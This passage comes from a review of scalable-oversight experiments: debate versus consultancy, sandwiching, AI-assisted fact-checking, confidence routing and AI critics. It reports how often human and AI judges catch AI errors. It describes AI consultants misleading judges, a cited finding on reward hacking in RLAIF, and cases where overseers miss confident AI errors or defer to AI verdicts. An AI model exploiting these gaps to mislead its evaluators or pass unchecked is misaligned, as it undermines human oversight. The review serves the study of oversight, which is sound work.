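| Carro and colleagues (2026) | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

In Michael and colleagues' study, debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies took four. In human consultancies, 52% of judges' mistakes came from failing to draw key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%), partly because GPT-4 argued poorly and repeated quotations.

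Khan and colleagues found an advantage for debate with AI debaters. In their tests with AI judges, selecting the most persuasive of several arguments raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Both studies let debaters show verified quotations from a text the judge could not see, so part of the benefit may come from finding evidence rather than from judging arguments better.

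Accuracy can hide confident mistakes, as Michael and colleagues' scoring shows. Judges scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, even though they were right in 74% of the consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of that, and the rest reflects confident mistakes.

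Evaluators' confidence can still be useful. In Khan and colleagues' study, the verdicts that evaluators gave on debates with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and covered 65% of the questions. An organisation could accept such verdicts and send the remaining questions to an expert.

The newest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), hid no text from participants. It asked members of the public about little-known technologies such as supersonic airliners, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

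The improvement is encouraging, but the final score is weak. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so the judges may have done no better than guessing. The nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tested five commercial AI models as judges. All five were weaker than the debaters, but they scored between 85% and 93% on the same claims before reading any debate. The human judges could have scored more than 25 points higher by accepting one of those models' answers.

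In a debate with assigned sides, the judge chooses between two debaters' answers instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer from the AI. A correct choice accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one, so the error catch rate and the false rejection rate merge into a single accuracy figure. To separate the two rates, researchers need to know which answer the AI would have given by itself.

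### When the AI chooses which side to defend

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues recorded that answer in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used AI models as judges on nine sets of two-option questions, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as consultant and debater. Gemini's own choice, which is the AI-alone baseline, was right on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

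When the side to argue was assigned, judges did better after debate than after consultancy on all three kinds of question. But compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped judges only when a text was hidden from them. Otherwise, the benefit was small or absent.

Kenton and colleagues then looked at the sessions in which the AI argued for its own choice. In open consultancy, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where a second AI argued for the other answer, judges did much better than in open consultancy when the first AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right.

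This benefit did not show up in overall accuracy. Open debate was less accurate than open consultancy on the hidden-text questions and at best equal on the others. When the AI is right 88% of the time, raising the error catch rate by 20 points adds only 2.4 points to accuracy, and a rise of less than three points in the false rejection rate cancels that gain. A developer who compared accuracy alone would discard the set-up that catches more errors, even if missed errors did far more harm than false rejections.

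Judges also caught fewer errors in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the AI makes its own mistakes on harder questions, whereas researchers assign wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike. Catch rates from assigned consultancy therefore probably overstate how often judges would catch an AI's own mistakes.

Results with AI judges may not apply to people. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, narrowly missing statistical significance.

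### Scoring whether truthful answers do better

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judges' accuracy is the wrong test of an oversight method. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With a capable AI and a weak judge, OpenTrust would be more accurate than any method that relied on the judge's own assessment, even though it provides no oversight.

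They propose measuring how much better the AI does by telling the truth:

agent score difference = ln(p_right) − ln(p_wrong)

Here p_right is the judge's probability for the right answer after the AI has argued for it, and p_wrong is the judge's probability for the wrong answer after the AI has argued for that one. The two come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 100%. If p_right is 80% and p_wrong is 60%, the score is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero no matter how accurate the AI is, because the judge fully believes whichever answer the AI argues for.

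Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 primary-school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Their results use a version based on squared errors, which equals twice the difference between p_right and p_wrong and so has a maximum of 2.

| Set-up | Score | Advantage of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 | 68–71 points |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
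| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Assigned consultancy | 0.28–0.37 | 14–18 points |

The judge did much worse with consultancy than with no help, apparently because conversing with the judge gave the AI more chances to mislead. Earlier studies had used assigned consultancy as the baseline for debate, so part of debate's apparent success may come from a weak baseline. But this was a small test with one AI judge, and people may be harder to mislead about simple sums.

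The agent score difference suits questions about training, since a model that learns from verdicts should be rewarded more for true answers than for false ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in how an AI judge scored them. The measure is less useful for deciding whether to release a piece of work. With yes-or-no verdicts, an evaluator who accepts 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones gets a logarithmic score of 2.3, while evaluator B gets 0.8, even though the first evaluator rejects 90% of right answers. The measure also depends on whether the AI will argue well for an answer it knows to be false. Because it is an average, it can hide a rare but disastrous error that the evaluator always accepts.

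### Which measures still work

| Measure | For evaluators who could not do the task | What to add or change |
|---|---|---|
| Error catch rate | Transfers | Ask where the error is and why it is one |
| False rejection rate | Transfers | For partly wrong outputs, also report the share of marks that are justified |
| d′ and criterion | Transfer | Calculate them from verdicts on all the AI's answers, not just disagreements |
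| ROC area | Transfers | Ask for the probability that the AI's answer is right |
| Final accuracy | Needs changing | Give the AI-alone baseline, and state whether the AI chose its own answers |
| Loss against an ideal decision-maker | Needs changing | Define what a check could have revealed, since the evaluator's own answer may be a guess |
| Agent score difference | Made for oversight | Report the error catch rate and false rejection rate alongside it |
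| RAIR and RSR | Fail if the first answer is a guess or missing | Use the error catch rate and false rejection rate |
| Weight of advice and switch fraction | Fail for the same reason | Ask for a verdict on the AI's answer |
| Agreement rate | Fails, as it does for decision aids | Split it by whether the AI was right |

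## Experiments with evaluators who lack the expertise

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of sandwiching, with encouraging results, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered hard four-option questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. The questions came from MMLU, a set of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. They could question the assistant however they liked, and could wipe its memory to see whether it would give the same answer.

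| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the AI scored higher than either the AI alone or people alone. The AI's help closed about 55% of the gap between non-experts and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY, by the sandwiching formula. Participants also described methods that sound like real checking. They asked about individual facts before asking for the answer, asked the AI separately whether each option was true or false, and requested quotations they could look up in the story.

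The results come from only four people per question set. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each set who did far better than the others without help (84% and 89%) and so hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which nobody supervising a more capable AI could do, although their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the work. They sometimes accepted plausible but false claims. When the four people's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

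### Catching errors or filling gaps

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger AI, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest.

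The pattern does not prove this, because hard questions take longer to discuss and people get more of them wrong however carefully they check. But the simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest would have been enough to produce the result, without anyone finding a flaw in what the AI wrote. Someone who scores 57% on four-option questions by knowing some answers and guessing the others must know about 43% of them. If they defer to an AI that is right on 57% of the remaining questions, they score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 76%, compared with the observed 75%. This estimate is probably too high, because questions that people find hard tend to be hard for an AI too.

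A gain of this kind shrinks as models improve. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the AI is right on a share m of all questions, then

gain over the AI alone = k(1 − m)

With k at 43%, the gain is 18 percentage points when the AI is right 57% of the time, four points at 90% and less than half a point at 99%. This calculation assumes that the AI's errors fall evenly on questions the person knows and questions they don't, so the error catch rate stays at 43%. In practice the catch rate would probably also fall as the AI improves, because a model that has learned more facts no longer makes the mistakes a layperson could correct from memory, and its remaining errors are mostly on questions laypeople cannot answer.

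The explanation does not fit the QuALITY results. Participants had not read the stories, the length of the conversation made no difference, and people still beat the AI by ten points. They could search the text for a phrase the AI had mentioned, so they probably did check its answers.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gives some evidence that people add less to a stronger AI. Participants answered MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning while chatting with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Those using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. Those using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone on 15% and worse on 57%.

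People rejecting good advice explains only part of this shortfall. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people ended up wrong on questions that GPT-4o alone always got right. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of them, often because people had asked a different question or left out information. When people ended up right on questions that the AI alone almost always got wrong, the AI had given them the right answer in nearly half of the conversations. Counting those conversations as caught errors would credit people with rejecting mistakes that the AI did not make in them. In a study with free conversation, the error catch rate should therefore be calculated from what the AI told the person, not from what it answered in a separate test.

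The separate test is also easy to get wrong. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed the same data, put GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71%, and found that people working with it did better. When Chang and colleagues let GPT-4o answer in its own words instead of with a single letter, people working with it did worse on maths than GPT-4o did alone.

### Questions that people could not answer from memory

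Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment so that people could contribute little knowledge of their own. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was GPT-3.5, which was right on three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that it was usually right but not always. For each question:

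1. The person stated how likely each option was to be right.
2. Half of the participants then read two arguments written by the AI, one for each option.
3. Everyone questioned the AI, after a tutorial on the methods that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.
4. The person stated the probabilities again.

People spent a median of seven minutes on a question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was significantly below the AI's 75% (p = .007), so they would have scored higher by submitting the AI's answer every time.

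On average, people moved towards the AI's answer by 1.51 log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started out 50% confident in the AI's answer would end at 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. People could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but talking to the AI still made them more confident in its wrong answers.

The overall accuracy doesn't show how few of the AI's errors people caught. Each of the 192 people in this experiment saw one wrong answer from the AI, and people ended up right despite it in the 72 conversations mentioned earlier, so the error catch rate was 37.5%. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies a false rejection rate of about 18%. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have been right on half of the questions it got wrong. Accuracy rose by 16 points only because the AI was right on the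 other three quarters of the questions.

The 37.5% figure overstates how often questioning the AI helped people recognize its wrong answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI changed its position during the conversation and argued for the right answer. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six had learned nothing useful, one consulted an outside source and one already knew the answer. Questioning the AI helped in the remaining 40 cases, which are 21% of its wrong answers.

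Recchia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. The best result, 84.9%, came from imitating a participant who had held unusually long conversations. The researchers think this worked by making the AI reconsider its first answer. Such a method can improve the AI's answers without making people any better at judging them. Luck probably also contributed to the result, since it was the best of 192 attempts.

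### The effect of seeing both arguments

People who read arguments for both options moved less towards the AI's answer than those who did not (1.07 against 1.60 log-odds). They were also right more often when the AI was wrong (p < .001). The researchers had not planned to test this. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the planned tests found no significant benefit.

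These results are compatible, because only a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong. Catching 16 percentage points more of the errors would by itself raise overall accuracy by only four points. With about 384 answers in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear whether the arguments improved discrimination or just made people more cautious. In a planned test, the researchers looked for a larger difference between movement towards right answers and movement towards wrong ones and did not find one (p = .48), which suggests general caution. But they also did not find that people who read the arguments became less accurate when the AI was right, as more cautious people normally would. A follow-up would need to make accuracy on the AI's wrong answers its main planned outcome and show each person more than one wrong answer.

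Whether the arguments looked useful depends on the score used. They had no clear effect on overall accuracy, but people who saw them judged the AI's wrong answers more accurately. The squared error of people's stated probabilities was significantly higher with the arguments (p = .006), probably because the group without them placed more confidence in an AI that was right three times out of four.

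### Twenty minutes of web research

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people search the web, because a person who can only talk to the AI has nothing independent to compare its claims with. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly. The freelancers read each answer and then researched the question for about 20 minutes without using AI tools. They stated probabilities before seeing the answer, after reading it and after the research. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

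The guidance did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 74% of the time (p = .19). Among the first 67 participants, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. Over the whole experiment, people with guidance moved less towards the AI's answer when it was right and just as far when it was wrong, so if anything the guidance made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

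Neither group beat the AI's 75%, but we can learn almost nothing from these averages about how many errors people caught. Someone who accepts 32 of the 36 right answers and rejects three of the 12 wrong ones gets 35 questions right, or 73%, while catching only a quarter of the errors. Someone who accepts 26 right answers and rejects nine wrong ones gets the same score but catches three quarters of the errors.

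The probabilities people stated are more informative. For these questions, people on average became more confident in the AI's answer after reading it, and more confident again after 20 minutes of research. This happened even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right.

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. The group was small, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Scores in this group varied much more than those of the people who saw the AI's answers, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with four to six. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have moved participants' scores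 towards the AI's own, which would help people who are weak at research and hold back those who are strong at it.

### Whether confirmation bias explains the result

Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Consistent with this, many participants said they became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One of them, who had accepted a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

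Evaluators who look for a contradiction and find none are justified in becoming a little more confident in the AI's answer. Suppose 20 minutes of research uncovers a contradiction for 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An evaluator who starts out 75% sure of the answer should be 79% sure after finding no contradiction and 50% sure after finding one. When the AI is wrong, seven out of ten such evaluators will become slightly more confident without reasoning incorrectly.

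Average confidence in a wrong answer should still fall. In this example, the seven gain 0.25 log-odds each and the three lose 1.10 each, for an average drop of 0.15. Whatever the numbers, people who give their evidence the right weight will on average lose confidence in wrong answers, provided the evidence helps at all to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average rise in the experiment therefore needs an explanation, which could be confirmation bias or something else.

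Experts in law, surgery and Lojban judged that only 39% of the AI's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. This helps explain why the guidance failed, but not why confidence also rose in the group that received no guidance.

Confidence in wrong answers rose even among the later participants, whom the researchers did not tell to verify specific claims in the AI's answer. The researchers had told the first 67 participants to spend any spare time doing this, which would make a wrong answer look more reliable if most of its claims were true.

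A non-expert may misunderstand the relevant legal rule or miss the exception that decides the case. They could then become more confident in a wrong answer even if they don't favour the AI. QuALITY participants had an easier task because the answer was in a single story.

All the evidence about wrong answers comes from the same 12 questions, and the web may happen to be misleading on several of them.

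The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody was randomly assigned to research the same 12 questions without seeing the AI's answer. A better test would show some people the AI's wrong answer, some an equally well-written right answer and some no answer. The sources would be to blame if even people who saw no answer moved towards the wrong option, and the AI's answer would be to blame if only those who saw it did. To distinguish confirmation bias from simple deference, researchers would also have to examine what people searched for and how they interpreted what they found.

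There is some evidence that a wrong answer misleads people by itself. Bansal and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without written advice from an AI. Participants did not converse with the AI or do research. When Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the experiments question by question, people with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They may simply have deferred to the AI. Confirmation bias probably contributed to the result of the web research, but how much is unknown. Any of these explanations would be a problem for an organisation that relies on this kind of checking, though each calls for a different remedy.

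### Evidence from newer models

Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023 in both experiments, and nobody appears to have repeated either with a model from 2025 or 2026. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they wrote that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. They also caution that their results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly", because they tested only simple methods.

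In the closest recent experiment, by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made people more accurate, but talking to a single adviser did not. This fits the exploratory finding that arguments for both answers help when the AI is wrong. It does not replicate that finding, because the researchers assigned the side each AI argued. The experiment therefore cannot show how often people would reject a wrong answer that the AI had chosen itself.

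Carro and colleagues also combined several judges' answers. Taking a majority vote of people who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 46% to 65%. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Confidence only partly predicted accuracy. The 28% of individual post-debate judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time.

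Repeating the web-research experiment today would require harder questions to restore the error rate, because current models would probably get far more than three quarters of the old ones right. But experts must still be able to answer the harder questions reliably. The physicists who wrote research problems for GPT-6 Astra found that several of the model's apparent errors were actually their own.

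## Whether AI assistance helps evaluators catch AI errors

People in the experiments above caught few of the AI's errors by questioning it or searching the web. Another approach is to give evaluators an AI assistant that gathers evidence, suggests answers, splits the task into easier parts or points out flaws. An assistant can help people notice errors they would have missed, but it also makes its own errors, which people may adopt.

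Researchers find out which effect is larger by comparing evaluators with and without AI assistance on the same cases, separately for the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong. In most of these experiments, the person and an AI answer the same question, such as whether a sentence is accurate, so an "AI error" is a wrong answer from the AI.

### How accuracy can rise while corrections fall

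Suppose an AI answers 200 questions and gets 160 right. One group of people answers the same questions alone, and another answers them with the AI's help.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 160 the AI got right | 120 | 140 |
| Right, of the 40 the AI got wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 75% |

Accuracy rises by five points, although people now correct only half as many of the AI's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two shares that reveal the change:

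opportunity = cases where the human is right and the AI wrong ÷ all cases

risk = cases where the human is wrong and the AI right ÷ all cases

Here assistance cuts the opportunity from 10% to 5% and the risk from 20% to 10%. The opportunity limits how accurate people and the AI can be together. Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would be right on 90% of the questions without assistance (the AI's 80% plus 10%), but on only 85% with it (80% plus 5%).

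Evaluators' overall accuracy can rise with AI assistance even if they correct fewer of the AI's errors. The AI is right much more often than it is wrong, so a small gain in accuracy on the cases it gets right can outweigh a much larger loss on the cases it gets wrong. This happens more easily as the AI improves.

On questions with two options, people's accuracy when the AI is wrong equals the error catch rate. With more options, someone can reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one, so accuracy understates how many errors people catch.

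### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested nine kinds of assistance on a real oversight task at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the answer key.

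The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check a sentence in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Search the web for each claim.
3. Select relevant quotations, word for word, as evidence.
4. Explain what the evidence implies about each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the confidence score. The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while unassisted participants averaged 75.1%.

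Ten separate groups of about 70 people then worked on sentences with low confidence scores. One group had no assistance, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences with scores of 62% or less. The assistant's verdict on these was right 60.5% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall |
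|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

People who saw only search results and evidence did better on sentences the AI got right (p = .009) and no worse on those it got wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped people even more where the AI was right, but made them much less accurate where it was wrong (p < .001), slightly below chance (50%).

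Signal detection theory separates how well people tell right from wrong (d′) from how readily they side with the AI (the criterion). If we count agreeing with the AI's verdict as accepting it, d′ is 0.85 without assistance, 1.18 with evidence and 0.95 with reasoning and verdicts. The criterion rises from 0.14 without assistance to 0.23 with evidence and 0.60 with reasoning and verdicts. Evidence therefore mainly made people better at telling right from wrong, while the display with reasoning and verdicts mainly made them readier to side with the AI.

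Evidence from an AI did no harm even when the AI had reached the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues point out that the assistant could find sound evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. A person who sees the quotations without the AI's conclusion can still reach the right verdict.

Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference to accuracy (68.7%), and participants spent longer on them than on any other display. Another group saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Compared with unassisted people, this group did no worse where the AI was wrong but no better where it was right, and its overall accuracy was 64.9%. Recchia and colleagues had found that arguments for both answers helped somewhat when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that their participants may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest display.

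Warnings and extra pay for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance on the AI. The interface warned participants that the output could mislead them. In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgements right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong.

The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Evidence was the only one of the nine kinds of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy, and that result (p = .023) would not be significant after the usual correction for nine comparisons. Among people who could earn the bonus, evidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

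The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round open to the same participants, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and evidence no longer helped. Showing everything, including the confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004). An organisation that tested an assistant on new staff could therefore keep using it after it had started to make them less accurate.

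### Candidate answers and subtasks

Another kind of assistance shows people several possible answers, in the hope that they will notice when the AI's top answer is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with questions ranging from graduate-level science to whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. They showed people the two most likely answers according to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. The test covered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, and three people answered each one.

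The two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. On questions the AI got right, their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% (p = .006). On those it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance (p = .213). Xu and colleagues conclude that people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions. About 24 of the 36 additional correct answers were on questions the AI got right. The other 12 were on questions it got wrong, so the display may also have helped people correct some errors, but 76 such questions are too few to tell.

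When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of the cases where they adopted a suggestion, compared with 28.9% where they rejected both.

Shi and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 416 people and 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers collected three answers per item in each of three conditions and took the most common of the three as the human answer.

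In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and without confidence scores. In another, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then combined the answers for the person to review. In the third condition, people worked without assistance.

| | Without help | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Without help | Subtasks (Gemini) |
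|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where that model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

(The first row is calculated from other published figures.)

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items and wrong on about 1,370. Unassisted people were right on about 500 of the items Sonnet got wrong, and people who saw candidate answers were right on about 280. The opportunity, which is the share of all items that Sonnet got wrong and people got right, fell from 12.7% to about 7%, while overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. With the subtasks, overall accuracy rose by two percentage points even though people corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors.

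For the household robot, a missed error means letting it carry out an unsafe plan. Unassisted people let through 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans. They let through 18.8% when given candidate answers and 15% when given subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance.

In Xu and colleagues' study, participants seemed to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues hid the AI's ranking by shuffling the candidates, but people still tended to choose the one it had ranked highest. When that candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. Both tasks had two options, so random choice would have done much better. People may have found the same answer plausible as the AI did, or the explanation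 for it may have been more persuasive.

In one of the deception cases, an AI gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted people called this deceptive. Sonnet's explanation for the opposite answer was that the claim was truthful, and two of the three people who read it agreed. Shi and colleagues chose this example from the items on which assistance had the largest effect, so it is not typical.

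Splitting the task can also distract people from the question. In a version that Xu and colleagues tested, the AI divided a conversation about gardening into subtasks on gardening. None of them covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which people were supposed to judge. The method brought no improvement on any of the three deception datasets. In Shi and colleagues' study, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks on a set of questions about world cultures, so participants mostly reviewed its answers.

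These comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the fall in corrections. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and cannot confirm that they assigned people at random. They also scored people against answers that each model gave in a separate test, where it could search the web for two of the datasets. The assistants people used had no search, which may help explain why candidate answers reduced accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points. Each method used a different model, so the study also cannot show which method is better. Still, corrections fell sharply with both methods, which fits what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people the AI's verdicts.

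Two problems with the data nearly changed the results. The unassisted condition included some older data, which gave it about seven answers per question on one dataset, compared with three in the other conditions. Majority votes are more accurate when more people vote, so unassisted people looked better than they were. On another dataset, the program that read the answers silently dropped 26% of the unassisted ones because of their format, but almost none from people working with subtasks. This accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset. Studies that compare kinds of assistance should report how many usable answers each condition produced.

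### Sending doubtful cases to people

Instead of showing people the AI's answer, an organisation can use the AI's answer when its confidence is high and ask people about the rest. This is called confidence-based routing. It improves accuracy only if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive:

gain over the AI alone = share of cases sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those cases)

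Jain and colleagues sent the 280 low-confidence sentences (14.6% of the total) to people who had no assistance. The majority vote was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the majority vote for these sentences raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the people judging them had seen search results and evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

Practice, rather than the evidence, could explain about half of the extra two points, because the researchers had opened that round to people who had taken part before. In the later round with practised participants, routing reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may slightly inflate the results.

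Routing also leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people reviewed. The other 125 or so were accepted without review. They make up about three quarters of the errors left in the 91.3% result, and better assistance for the reviewers could not have removed any of them.

Confidence is an even poorer guide in some of the cases that matter most for safety. Xu and colleagues measured how well GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The ROC area was about 0.8 on a general set of questions but about 0.5, chance level, on transcripts of possibly deceptive AI behaviour. Routing raised accuracy in their study only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

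Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and assistance. For each one, they picked the best rule for routing cases between people and the AI after seeing the results, but routing still averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone. This fits the earlier meta-analyses, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two. On the deception and robot-safety tasks, three routing methods all missed about 59% of the cases where people could have corrected the AI, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other tasks. Sometimes the AI gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked, and their rule counted that consistency as confidence.

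Routing questions by type has not worked yet either. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at recognising social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing someone into revealing an email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues wrote patterns like these into instructions for an AI that chose who should answer each question. Its choices were not significantly better than always using the AI's answers.

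Even so, unassisted people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, despite being less accurate than Gemini overall. Sonnet's errors were less correlated with people's errors (0.41) than with Gemini's (0.60). An organisation choosing a second judge should therefore consider which errors the judge corrects as well as its accuracy.

### AI critics that point out flaws

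An AI critic lists possible errors in another AI's answer instead of answering the question itself. In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to write such critiques of summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

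The researchers made the model produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so people may have become more willing to object rather than better at detecting flaws.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested AI critiques of code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted bugs in the code, and other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent around 50 minutes reviewing each piece. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

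The planted bugs were unusually difficult, although the usual worry is that planted errors are too easy. Contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which also made the bugs harder for people. The natural bugs were easier for people because the researchers included only those that an earlier reviewer had already noticed.

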